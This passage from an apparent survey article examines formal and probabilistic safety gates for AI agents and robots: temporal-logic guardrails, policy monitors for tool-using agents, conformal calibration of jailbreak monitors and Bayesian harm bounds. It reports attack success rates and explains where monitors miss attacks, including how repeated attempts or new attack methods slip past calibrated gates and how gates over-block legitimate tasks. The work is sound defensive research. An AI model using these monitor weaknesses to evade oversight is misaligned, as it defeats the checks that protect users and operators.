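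Koomullil tested this arrangement in a small experiment, with the gate in front of nine file-system tools. GPT-5 ignored more than 95% of the malicious instructions in a preliminary check, so Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions directly. The gate blocked 12 of them, short of the 95% target set in advance, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked five. The gate blocked none of six legitimate but destructive actions. Five of its six misses were deletions under a rule that allowed five in total, and it blocked the sixth deletion. The other miss moved a recently changed file, and the rule for moving files had no condition on age. With only 18 hand-picked actions, the percentages mean little, but every miss came from a gap in the rules rather than from a failure to enforce them.

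### Safety rules in temporal logic

Writing rules by hand is harder for a robot, because "do not block exits" means something different in every building. RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) present in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, has a language model write the detailed rules. This model does not receive the user's prompt, so an attacker cannot argue with it. It gets a few general rules, such as "do not physically harm anyone", and a map of the objects and places the robot has found. It translates each rule into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step" and F means "at some step from now on". If the map includes a person, the model might write

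G(not goto(person_1)),

which forbids the robot ever to drive to that person.

Software converts the combined formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the proposed plan one action at a time. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the robot follows the plan. Otherwise RoboGuard replaces the plan with one that satisfies the formula. This check is exact, so a plan that violates the formula never runs.

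Ravichandran and colleagues attacked a simulated robot with 70 harmful prompts in each of three environments. Their strongest attack prepared in advance succeeded 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. An attack that could read RoboGuard's internal state and adapt to it succeeded 5.2% of the time. The robot still completed every safe task.

Because the automaton makes no mistakes about the formula, the remaining failures must come from the formulas or the map. An ablation supports this. When the model had to write formulas without first writing out its reasoning, the success rate of attacks rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, and with more random sampling it reached 25.7%.

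Even an example that the paper presents as a success contains a translation error. For a doorway, the model reasoned that the robot "must leave immediately" but wrote

G(goto(doorway_1) → F(not goto(doorway_1))).

This formula only requires the robot to leave at some point. An automaton that enforced it correctly would still allow a plan that kept the robot in the doorway for any number of steps, provided that it eventually left. Expressing "immediately" requires the operator X, which means "at the next step".

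RoboGuard depends just as much on the robot's map. In one test, a user told a physical robot to find a person and collide with them. RoboGuard had no rule against this until the robot had seen someone and added them to its map. It then blocked the collision, but a robot with faulty sensors might never have added the person.

### Three systems for software agents

Software agents have an advantage over robots because a database records its own state exactly. Three systems from 2026 enforce company policies on these agents but differ in what they prove.

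*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a plan before it acts, as a graph of tool calls with conditions that determine which branch to take. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, then tries to prove that every call meets its tool's precondition, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy. In one example, a plan cancels a reservation if the customer booked it within the last 24 hours, but omits the required check that no flight has already departed. Dafny rejects the plan before the agent has called any tool, and the model repairs it.

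The agent can depart from its plan, so a monitor also checks each call as the agent makes it. This check is needed, because with GPT-5.4-mini on 50 airline tasks, runs with verified plans but no monitor still contained 12 violations. The plan is useful for rules about the future, such as "after writing a file, read it back". No single call breaks this rule, so a gate can't enforce it by blocking. Barrier functions have the same limit, because they prove that something never happens, while this rule requires that something eventually does.

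With the monitor running, He and colleagues found no violations in 207 tasks for any of the four models they tested. That result follows from the design, since the monitor and the scoring use the same rules. The team also corrected some of those rules while auditing the results.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which uses policies written in Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from recorded ones. FORGE keeps a graph of which messages, files and tool results may have influenced each action. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if the email's history includes both untrusted text and sensitive data. FORGE guarantees that a forbidden action never runs, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are right. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026)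 likewise treats a trustworthy record of where data came from as a prerequisite for rules that depend on history.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) uses a language model to translate a policy document into rules, then checks those rules for defects. The model extracted rules for an airline and a shop, and 37% of the airline's rules and 13% of the shop's could not have worked. For example, the instruction to authenticate the customer before doing anything else became a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the tools that authenticate. NOMOS finds such defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments, then repairs or rejects the rule.

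These checks show that a rule can operate, but not that it is the right rule. In a trial on telephone-company tasks, the policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The translated rule forbade requesting payment while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the policy allowed it. The rule still passed the structural checks. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations and finding that the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

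They also scored the results with an independent encoding of the policy. On airline tasks, the share of database-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, and on shop tasks from 30.8% to 6.9%. The 66.3% would be 36.8% under a more permissive reading of the clause on customer confirmation. These figures are more informative than a violation rate of zero measured against the system's own rules, because they reflect differences between the policy and those rules.

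### The cost in completed tasks

The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed with and without each system. AgentDojo tests whether instructions hidden in documents can hijack an agent, but the AgentDojo rows here are for runs without an attack.

| System | Tasks | Completed without | Completed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 | airline service | 64.0% | 88.0% |
| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 | shop service | 53.5% | 90.4% |
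| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 | long file and document tasks | 30.2% | 18.6% |
| FORGE, average of three models | airline service | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| FORGE, average of three models | shop service | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| FORGE, GPT-4o | AgentDojo, four areas | 83.7% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS, Gemma 4 26B | AgentDojo, banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |

Enforcement helped in customer service, where following the policy is part of the task. The tests compare the final database with the correct one, so an agent that makes a forbidden cancellation has already failed. When a call is blocked, the agent gets an error message and can try something else. Hong and colleagues suggest this explanation for their results, in which explicit checks raised GPT-5's completion rate from 68% to 70% on airline tasks and from 59% to 72% for an in-car assistant. The FORGE results also fit this explanation. Success rose by 31 percentage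 points in the 33 combinations of airline task and model where FORGE blocked something, and hardly changed in the other 117.

Planning probably accounts for much of Soteria's larger gains. Soteria also raises the cost per airline task with Opus 4.6 from $0.32 to $0.80.

AgentDojo tasks often require the agent to act on something it has just read, and the attacks rely on this too. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the payee's account number appears only in the bill. A rule that allows payments only to accounts the user has named or paid before would stop an attacker who edits the bill, but it would also prevent the agent from paying the real one. With NOMOS, the success rate of banking attacks fell from 46.5% to zero. The agent also completed fewer banking tasks, but there were only 16, so the drop could be chance. For tasks in the messaging program Slack, however, after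 one repair to a rule, the number of attacks that ran fell from 15 in 105 to none, and the share of tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

FORGE reduced the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also lowered the task completion rate by about 21 percentage points. A stricter policy, which forbids any consequential action after the agent has read untrusted text, lowered completion to 33.2%.

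Soteria's loss on file and document tasks is harder to judge. Without Soteria, Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the tasks but only 11.6% without breaking a rule, so Soteria's 18.6% is an improvement by the stricter measure. Whether that measure is the right one depends on the rule, since failing to read a file back after writing it, for example, usually does no harm.

### Proved rules with learned labels

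The rule against emailing sensitive data depends on labels that identify which data are sensitive. In one of FORGE's experiments, every file had a fixed security level, so the label was exact. Most companies have large numbers of unlabelled documents, and a classifier would have to label the confidential ones. FORGE allows this by using a threshold to turn the classifier's score into a yes or no.

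For the rule "no email goes to an outsider if its history includes a confidential file", the proof now guarantees that no confidential file reaches an outsider by email, provided every confidential file has the label. If the classifier misses one, the gate can approve an email that contains it, even though every step of the proof is still correct. An attacker can look for the files the classifier misses. If it misses 1% of confidential files and the agent can read 100 of them, an attacker could steal about one.

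False labels also do damage because they spread to later messages. FORGE treats each message from a language model as depending on everything the model has read so far. Suppose the classifier wrongly marks 1% of harmless files and the agent reads 50 in a session. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false label is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. After a false label, the gate blocks every email to an outsider for the rest of the session. An error rate that is acceptable for scoring single messages can make such a rule unusable.

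The mixed design still has an advantage over a monitor that judges the email itself. An agent could translate a confidential file into another language or hide it in computer code, and a monitor reading the email might miss it. The rule blocks the email anyway, because the file is in its history. A company can also label files before the agent runs and have people review the most important folders. An attacker who controls only the conversation cannot change those labels. The learned component's task is easier, but the guarantee is only as good as the evidence that its labels are correct.

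### Harms without a rule

The main objection to this approach is that many harms have no rule a program can check. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents and found that 85% state no verifiable requirement. Most give no rules at all, and others use instructions such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill" without defining "unsafe". Of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents, only one had checkable rules, and they applied to individual tasks. Some harms also involve no tool call. Most of the attacks that succeeded against FORGE on AgentDojo only needed the agent to write something in its final reply, which the monitor didn't check. A gate on tools can't stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon, and that harm is also hard to define in writing.

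Proponents reply that access, spending and deletion often have rules, because they depend on facts already in a database, such as who owns a record, how much money is left, or whether a flight has departed. Hong and colleagues reviewed the policies of three agents, for an airline, a car and a hospital. They judged that explicit checks could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, and that 88 of those 93 needed only simple checks, mostly on a call's arguments. This share is probably too high for agents in general, because two of the policies came from the few benchmarks with clear rules, and the researchers had language models write the hospital policy, partly from a prompt that asked for verifiable rules. But it is a reasonable estimate for an agent with a narrow job and a fixed set of tools, which is what many companies want to deploy.

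The remaining requirements concerned tone, made-up information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. A designer can sometimes make such a requirement checkable by changing it. The airline's policy forbids offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, and no simple program can decide what counts as asking. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer types the word "compensation". A program can enforce that rule without error, but the rule also denies compensation to a customer who asks for "money back".

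## The view that a bound on probability is the realistic goal

Any learned label or score will sometimes be wrong, so some researchers aim to limit how often a monitor fails rather than prove that it never does. The usefulness of a 1% limit depends on whether it applies to single actions, conversations or whole deployments, and on whether it holds for every possible input or only for inputs like those in a test set.

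### Barriers for random systems

Barrier certificates have had a probabilistic form for almost two decades. Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas (2007), in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, used one to compute an upper limit on the probability that a randomly moving system reaches the unsafe set. The function measures risk, so high values are bad. Call it R, with 1 − R in the role of B. For systems that move in steps, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, give these conditions:

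1. R(x) ≥ 0 for every state x.
2. R(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state x.
3. From every safe state x, the average of R over the possible next states is at most R(x).

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from x₀ is then at most R(x₀). If many runs start at x₀ and each stops when it reaches an unsafe state, the third condition keeps the average of R across the runs at or below R(x₀). If a share p of the runs has reached an unsafe state, that average is at least p, because R is at least 1 in unsafe states and never negative elsewhere. So p cannot exceed R(x₀). This is a case of Ville's inequality, a standard result about random quantities that do not rise on average.

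Suppose the cart rolls at speed 1, the driver brakes at every step, and the brakes fail independently on one step in ten. No ordinary barrier function exists for this cart, however large the gap, because a long enough run of failures takes it into the wall. But the three conditions hold for

R = 0.1^(d+1) while the cart is moving, and R = 0 once it has stopped.

The brakes work with probability 0.9, and R falls to 0. If they fail, which has probability 0.1, the gap shrinks by 1 and R becomes ten times larger. The average new value of R is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10R = R, as required. At d = 1, R is 0.01, so the chance of a crash is at most 1%.

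Many systems never come to rest. If an agent has some small chance of causing harm at every step, it will almost certainly cause harm eventually, and no useful R exists. The usual remedy is to let the average of R rise by up to c per step and to limit the time. Over T steps, the probability of harm is at most

R(x₀) + cT.

With R(x₀) = 0.01, c = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the limit is 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11. After 9,900 steps it reaches 1 and no longer constrains the probability.

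R can be a neural network. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) describes a method that trains one and checks it by bound propagation, splitting regions where necessary. Its certificates were often orders of magnitude larger than those of earlier methods, which mostly searched among simple functions such as low-degree polynomials. According to *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023), networks can also follow the true probability more closely than linear functions, and more neurons make the bound tighter. Verification is harder than in the deterministic case because the verifier has to bound an average over next states. The verifier therefore needs a transition model that gives the probability of each next state, or at least bounds on it.

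### How misses add up

The limit of 0.11 applies to a whole run of 1,000 steps, whereas a monitor's miss rate on a test set applies to a single dangerous action. If a monitor misses 0.1% of dangerous actions, and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 1,000 such actions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a miss rate of about one in 100,000.

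Rates that low are hard to establish by testing. A monitor with miss rate p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1%, the monitor has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests, so 3,000 tests without a failure support a 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate of about 0.1%, and no lower. A monitor that caught all 3,000 dangerous actions in testing could still have a 63% chance of missing at least one of the next 1,000. If it fails one test, the same limit requires about 4,700 tests. A limit of one in 100,000 requires about 300,000 tests with no failures.

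The 63% figure assumes that misses are independent. Without that assumption, the chance of at least one miss in 1,000 dangerous actions could be anywhere from 0.1%, if one flaw causes all the misses and they occur together, to 100%, if they are evenly spread. The average stays at one miss per 1,000 dangerous actions. Tests also depend on independence, since 3,000 rewordings of one attack provide much less evidence than 3,000 different attacks.

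### Choosing a threshold by conformal calibration

Conformal methods use a set of examples to set a monitor's threshold so that it limits the error rate on the next example, whatever distribution the examples come from. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) applies these methods to multi-turn jailbreaks and works with any monitor that scores a conversation as it develops.

Suppose a developer has 99 conversations in which attackers obtained a harmful reply. For each one, the developer records the highest harm score up to and including that reply. The gate checks each reply before the user sees it, so it would have stopped the attack at any threshold up to this score. The developer sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest of the 99 scores, which would have stopped 95 of the attacks. If a 100th attack comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100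 places in the ranking. The gate stops the attack in 95 of those places, so the probability of a successful attack is at most 5%.

This argument assumes that the 100 conversations are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. The assumption allows turns within a conversation to depend on one another, so an attacker may adapt as the conversation goes on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could satisfy the assumption by hiring red teams at random from a pool.

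The guarantee limits only the average miss rate over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. Limiting that average to 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration attacks, and the gate has to stop every one of them. If no two scores are equal, about 37% of sets of 999 attacks would still give a threshold whose true miss rate is above 0.1%. Cutting this 37% to 5% takes about 3,000 attacks, as many as ordinary testing requires.

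The guarantee puts no limit on false alarms. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded at a threshold that stopped 5% of harmless conversations. The target models had instructions to comply with requests, so stopping attacks depended mostly on the gate.

| Attacks | Best existing classifier | Conf-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4.1, against GPT-5 | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, against Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 12.5% |
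| Written by human red-teamers, against Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.2% | 47.2% |

Zhang and colleagues could still set a threshold that guarantees a 5% limit against the human attacks, but it would stop far more than 5% of harmless conversations. Calibration sets the trade-off between misses and false alarms without making the monitor any better at telling attacks from ordinary requests. (Conf-Guard's small advantage in the table comes from an extra score for unusual text.)

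### What the percentage counts

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, use conformal calibration to control an agent that operates a phone. A learned monitor scores each proposed tap or swipe, and the gate lets it run if the score is low enough. From n labelled actions, they choose the highest threshold for which

(harmful actions that the gate would let run + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

They write that setting α to 0.01 keeps harmful actions to 1% of those the agent carries out on its own. But the formula divides by all proposed actions, including those the gate blocks. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and the gate allows 200, of which 10 are harmful, the formula gives 1%, though 5% of the actions the agent carried out were harmful. And if only 0.5% of proposed actions are harmful, even a gate that allows everything meets the limit. Conf-Guard avoids this problem by calibrating on attacks alone.

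An average can also hide the cases that matter most. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) points out that a tool call may meet its overall error limit while a rare field, such as the account that receives a payment, exceeds its own. If account numbers make up 1% of all fields, a 1% limit on errors across fields would allow every account number to be wrong. The paper proposes calibrating each kind of field separately, which requires enough examples of each.

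*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks a model's reply claim by claim, goes back to rewrite claims that a guardrail model flags, and certifies a limit on the risk of the result. Measured risk stayed below the limit of 0.10 in every setting tested. However, the paper defines risk as one minus the probability that the guardrail model assigns to "safe", so a harmful reply that the model confidently mistakes for a safe one counts as low-risk. The certificate therefore limits the guardrail model's risk score for the final text, which may differ a lot from how often the text is harmful.

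Conformal calibration can limit false alarms instead of misses, and then the developer needs only harmless examples. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) did this for models that screen email for phishing and spam, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. Compared with an ordinary tuned threshold, it lowered Claude Sonnet 4's false-alarm rate from 4.0% to 0.8%, but it also lowered the share of bad emails caught from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, the share caught fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. GPT-4o had given only ten distinct scores, so the threshold could be adjusted only in large steps. Averaging three randomised runs gave 105 distinct scores and raised the share caught to 73.2%.

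### A bound from every plausible theory

A gate could also estimate the probability of harm separately for each action. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) derives an upper limit on this probability for an agent that doesn't know how the world works. It starts with a list of theories that each assign probabilities to observations and to harm. Bayes' rule then gives each theory a posterior probability, which is its plausibility given the data so far.

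Suppose three theories disagree about an action:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.6 |

The average probability of harm is 1.45%, but if C is true, the real figure is 60%. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the highest estimate from any theory that is still plausible. They rank the theories by posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.05, they keep A and B, and the limit is 2%. With α = 0.01, they also keep C, and the limit rises to 60%.

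If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability (its probability before any data), then with probability at least 1 − δ the limit is correct for every action at every time. With equal priors of one third, α = 0.01 gives about 97% confidence and α = 0.05 about 85%. The proof uses the same inequality as the stochastic barrier. One divided by the true theory's posterior probability does not rise on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. This means the true theory probably stays in the set.

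This guarantee doesn't need independent data or a fixed source of inputs, but it can make a gate extremely cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested it in a game with ten options and up to 25 rounds, in which too large a reward sets off an explosion and ends the game. The test used 1,024 equally likely theories, so the guarantee is empty unless α is below 1/1,024. With α close to zero, the gate rejected almost every action. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a gate that averaged over the theories.

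The game also shows how risk accumulates. Even a gate given the true theory had a high rate of explosions when it allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of harm. At 10% per round, the chance of an explosion within 25 rounds is 93%.

For a real agent, the list of theories would have to include a correct account of everything that bears on harm, and nobody can compute exact posteriors over such a list. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate these posteriors. They list the networks' errors as an open problem, including how to ensure that the agent has not learned to exploit those errors. A learned estimate of the limit is also a learned harm monitor, so its errors need to be bounded too.

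Later work combines Bayesian estimation with invariance for a system whose physics is mostly known. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated car that keeps to its lane on a road of unknown slipperiness, which it estimates as it drives. Let Ψ be the probability, given the current estimate, that the car stays in its lane for a set time ahead. The controller treats Ψ − (1 − ε) as a barrier function and allows only actions that keep the function's average next value above a fixed share of its present value. The average of Ψ across runs then never falls below 1 − ε, though Ψ can be much lower in an individual run. The method is less cautious than one that assumes the worst plausible theory, because it averages over possible road conditions.

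### New inputs and adaptive attackers

The table shows how much of each guarantee remains when the inputs in deployment differ from those the developer planned for.

| Guarantee | New kinds of input | An attacker who adapts to the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic barrier certificate | holds if the transition model covers them | holds if condition 3 is true for every move the attacker can make |
| Upper limit from random tests | weakens by at most the size of the change | fails, leaving a list of attacks that did not work |
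| Conformal limit on misses | weakens by at most the size of the change | fails |
| Conformal limit on false alarms | weakens by at most the size of the change | holds unless the attacker can affect harmless inputs or calibration data |
| Bayesian limit on harm | holds if the true theory is on the list and covers them | holds for exact posteriors, but not for learned approximations |

The size of the change is the total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability under the old source and its probability under the new one. If the distance is ε, a limit of α becomes α + ε. For example, if one attack in ten uses a method absent from the calibration data, and the gate misses all of those attacks, a 5% miss rate can rise to 14.5%. If every attacker switches to the new method, the calibration no longer puts any limit on the miss rate.

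In experiments, moderate changes in the data after calibration have made the bounds moderately less reliable. Bista and colleagues calibrated a small classifier on one collection of harmless emails and tested it on another, where its false-alarm rate was 2.1% instead of the target 1%. When Zhang and colleagues calibrated monitors on ten attack strategies and tested them on three others, the guarantee still held for most monitors but failed for some. Developers can partly correct for a known change by giving more weight to the calibration examples that resemble deployment. Feng and colleagues do this for phone apps, but if an app is missing from the calibration data, there are no examples to reweight.

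An attacker can get past a gate that has a conformal bound on its miss rate by trying existing methods repeatedly. If the gate stops each attempt with 95% probability, at least one of 14 independent attempts will get through more than half the time, and the attacker can then reuse the one that worked. Bounds on false alarms are more reliable because people with harmless requests aren't searching for wording that triggers the gate.

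A stochastic barrier certificate can cover attackers because Condition 3 has to hold for every choice the attacker could make, with the average taken only over the random part. In a chatbot, the attacker chooses the messages, and the random part is the sampling of tokens, whose probabilities the software computes exactly. Checking one step from one text is therefore feasible, but a certificate needs a function R that passes this check at every text, and nobody has found one for harm.

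A learned certificate may also stop being valid after deployment, and Cao and colleagues propose a statistical alarm for this. The alarm keeps a score M, which starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1 + λδ after each step. Here δ is the change in R, and λ is a nonnegative weight chosen before the step and small enough to keep M from going negative. If the certificate is valid, R does not rise on average, and neither does M. If the alarm goes off when M reaches 20, Ville's inequality therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% per run.

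The alarm has no matching limit on missed failures. Suppose λ is 5 and R starts at 0.01. If R rises by 0.02 at every step, M reaches 20 after 32 steps, when R is 0.65 and the system is still safe. If R jumps straight to 1, M is only 5.95, and the system may be in an unsafe state with no alarm. In a test on a learned robot policy, adding a preset intervention to the alarm reduced the number of unsafe runs and added 0.43 milliseconds per step.

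Similar alarms exist for language models. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes one that compares how likely a monitor's scores are in failed and successful runs. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) describes another that software can check after every tool call. These alarms too limit false alarms. One harmful tool call can cause damage before enough evidence accumulates to trigger either of them.

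## What invariance requires of text and tool actions

Every barrier certificate, exact or probabilistic, refers to a state, a transition model and an unsafe set. For the cart, all three fit in a few lines. For a conversation, the unsafe set is harder to write down than the transition model. For an agent that works on other people's computers, all three may be unavailable.

### What the state has to contain

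A language model's next-token probabilities, with its weights fixed, depend only on the text so far. The whole conversation is therefore a complete state for predicting text, but a shorter summary may not be. BarrierSteer, for instance, uses one layer's activations at the latest token. Later tokens can also depend, through attention, on stored activations from every earlier token, so two conversations with the same activations at that layer and token can continue differently.

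An agent's state also includes files, accounts and the people it deals with, and the agent learns about these only through its tools. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) formally separates the state of the world from the agent's record of it. The world moves from state to state, while the agent chooses each action based on its past observations and actions. A monitor usually has the same limited record. It may receive a message that a backup succeeded but have no way to check the disk.

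### Two conversations with one summary

Suppose Ana and Ben each use a medical chatbot. Early on, Ana mentions that penicillin gives her a severe reaction. Ben has no allergies and doesn't mention any. Twenty messages later, each asks whether to take the amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin, that a dentist has prescribed, and the chatbot is about to answer "Yes, as prescribed". If the unsafe set contains every conversation in which the chatbot recommends a drug to someone who has reported an allergy to it, this answer would put Ana's conversation in the unsafe set but not Ben's.

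Now suppose the monitor compresses each history h into a summary e(h) and computes B from that. If the two conversations, with the answer included, have the same summary z, then:

- B(z) must be below zero, because Ana's conversation is unsafe;
- B(z) must be at or above zero for the gate to let Ben have his answer.

Because z doesn't record the allergy, no function can do both, and more training data would not help. A sound barrier function can still give z a negative value and refuse them both. But if the system can start in a conversation like Ben's, the condition on starting states rules out even that.

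Two summaries of 768 numbers will seldom be identical, but close ones cause a milder form of the same problem. If B changes by at most L per unit of distance and the summaries are δ apart, their scores differ by at most Lδ. With L = 2 and δ = 0.01, the best possible scores are +0.01 for Ben and −0.01 for Ana. A verifier would also have to split its regions finely enough to separate the two points. The dialogue barrier's training favors states that retain whatever helps predict the next reply, and an old remark about an allergy may help little with that until someone mentions a drug.

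Keeping the full transcript would solve Ana's problem, but users with different intentions can produce identical transcripts. A novelist and a poisoner, for example, can ask the same question about the same poison. Control theory usually handles this kind of ambiguity by tracking every state that fits the observations and allowing an action only if it is safe in all of them. With text, the observations nearly always fit a user who means harm, so this rule would treat every user as if they did. Monitors for weapons questions come close to such a policy, which probably partly explains why Fable 5's first biology gate stopped so many ordinary questions.

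### Which histories still allow a safe continuation

Because text is only ever added to a history, one that contains harmful output will still contain it after any continuation, including an apology. For a history that is still safe, the useful question is whether some continuation keeps it safe.

Suppose the model can always stop or refuse, and doing so never causes harm. Then every history outside the unsafe set has a safe continuation. A perfect classifier of harmful text would be a valid control barrier function if the gate applied it to each proposed piece of text before the user saw it. Unlike the cart's failure, harm in such a conversation is always avoidable until it occurs, so a critic would add nothing to a perfect classifier.

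Refusal is usually safe in a chat, but cutting off a reply partway through can be dangerous. Suppose a reply reads "Take two tablets every four hours, but no more than eight in a day." If the gate cuts it off after "hours", the reader may take twelve in a day, so the safe action at that point is to finish the sentence. A gate that holds text back until it has checked a whole sentence would avoid this problem.

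Refusal is less dependable once an agent has started to act. If an agent changing a company's passwords stops after cancelling the old ones but before giving the new ones to every program that needs them, the company is locked out of its own systems. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a guaranteed system to have a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of their paper, describes how such a backup makes the proof easier. The verifier checks, a couple of steps ahead, that the system will still be in a state from which the backup can recover, and if the check fails, the backup takes over. The verifier therefore doesn't have to prove that the main controller will always be safe. For the password agent, the recoverable states are those from which a simple script can finish the change or restore the old passwords.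 The designer can enlarge this set by keeping the old passwords valid until the new ones work.

### Harm from harmless steps

Some harms belong to no single step. Suppose a hospital's assistant answers questions about an anonymous patient in a town of 60,000 people. A state is unsafe if the answers so far narrow the patient down to fewer than ten people. The patient's sex halves the number of candidates, the year of birth divides it by 80 and the occupation divides it by 50. If these facts are independent, the numbers are:

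| Facts disclosed | People who match |
|---|---|
| Sex | 30,000 |
| Year of birth | 750 |
| Occupation | 1,200 |
| Sex and year of birth | 375 |
| Sex and occupation | 600 |
| Year of birth and occupation | 15 |
| All three | 7.5 |

Revealing any one or two of these facts is acceptable, but revealing all three is not, so whichever answer comes last causes the harm. A monitor that scores each answer separately will pass all three if it would pass each one alone. A barrier function over the history, B = (people who match) − 10, catches the last answer because the gate includes that answer when it computes B, before the assistant gives it.

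The state also has to count disclosures about each patient across all conversations. Otherwise, someone who asks each question in a new conversation gets all three facts, while B never falls below 740 in any one conversation. The hospital can keep this count, but it can't count what outsiders already know. If a newspaper has reported the patient's occupation, the other two facts are enough to cross the threshold. A careful designer would therefore treat anything a stranger could find out as already disclosed, and the assistant would answer fewer questions.

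### From a spending floor to an injury

A minimum bank balance of $300 defines an unsafe set exactly. The bank's records show whether a state is in the set when the gate has to decide, and two people who read them will agree.

"Helps someone cause injury" has none of these advantages. If a user asks an assistant for someone's home address, whether the answer helps cause an injury depends on why the user wants it, whether that person is hiding from the user, and what the user does later.

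Counting a state as unsafe only once an injury has happened makes the unsafe set clearer, but it leaves almost nothing in the safe set. If the transition model lets the user do anything a person could do with an address, an injury can follow any disclosure, so a barrier function would forbid every disclosure. To allow some, the model has to specify which users won't cause an injury, or put an upper bound on the probability that they will, and nobody has a model of people with a guaranteed error bound.

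A precise definition of harm would help with part of this. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, give one for use with causal models, which are sets of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. One variable is the outcome, and every outcome has a utility between 0 and 1 for the person concerned. The model also has a default utility, which is roughly what that person could normally expect. An action harms the person if:

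1. the actual outcome has a utility below the default; and
2. for some alternative action, doing this rather than the alternative caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

The default separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters expect tips and depend on them, but not in a country where they don't.

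The definition can also show where two people disagree. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead too late for its driver, Bob, to take over within the ten seconds the system allows. The car steers into the safety fence, and Bob is mildly hurt. This outcome has a utility of 0.5, compared with 0 for a collision and a default of 1 for no injury. The swerve counts as harm under the definition because its test of causation can hold fixed the fact that the two cars never collided. Given that fact, Bob would have been unhurt if his car had not swerved.

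Beckers and colleagues also define "strict harm", which excludes cases where the alternative would have turned out worse. The manufacturer can say that the swerve was not strict harm, since the only alternative in its model was to do nothing. Bob can add an alternative in which the car alerts him and he steers around the obstacle. In that model the swerve is strict harm, and the definition doesn't determine which model is right.

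*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses a default action instead of a default utility. Under its definition the default action never causes harm, so if the default is to decline, every refusal is harmless. With a default utility, a chatbot that refuses to explain how to stop heavy bleeding may harm the person who asked, if people can normally expect that help.

Each group objects to the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare, severe reaction. The doctor took the obvious default action and still harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition labels some harmless actions as harmful because it leaves too much freedom in choosing which facts to hold fixed.

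Neither definition is ready to use in a gate. Both define harm by an action's actual outcome, but a gate has to allow or block the action beforehand, so it would need a bound that covers everything that might follow. The causal model would also have to include what the user does next. Still, the definitions replace one vague question with explicit choices of utilities, alternatives and defaults, which others can inspect and dispute. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Halpern, adopt the default-utility definition as a starting point, though they describe putting it into a complex model of the world as "to put it mildly, a challenge".

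### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI systems in high-stakes roles should come with quantitative guarantees, using the same parts as the barrier method. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The world model may be deliberately vague. It can return a set of probability distributions for a given state and action, and it can represent a person as a set of possible behaviours. The proof must cover everything in these sets.

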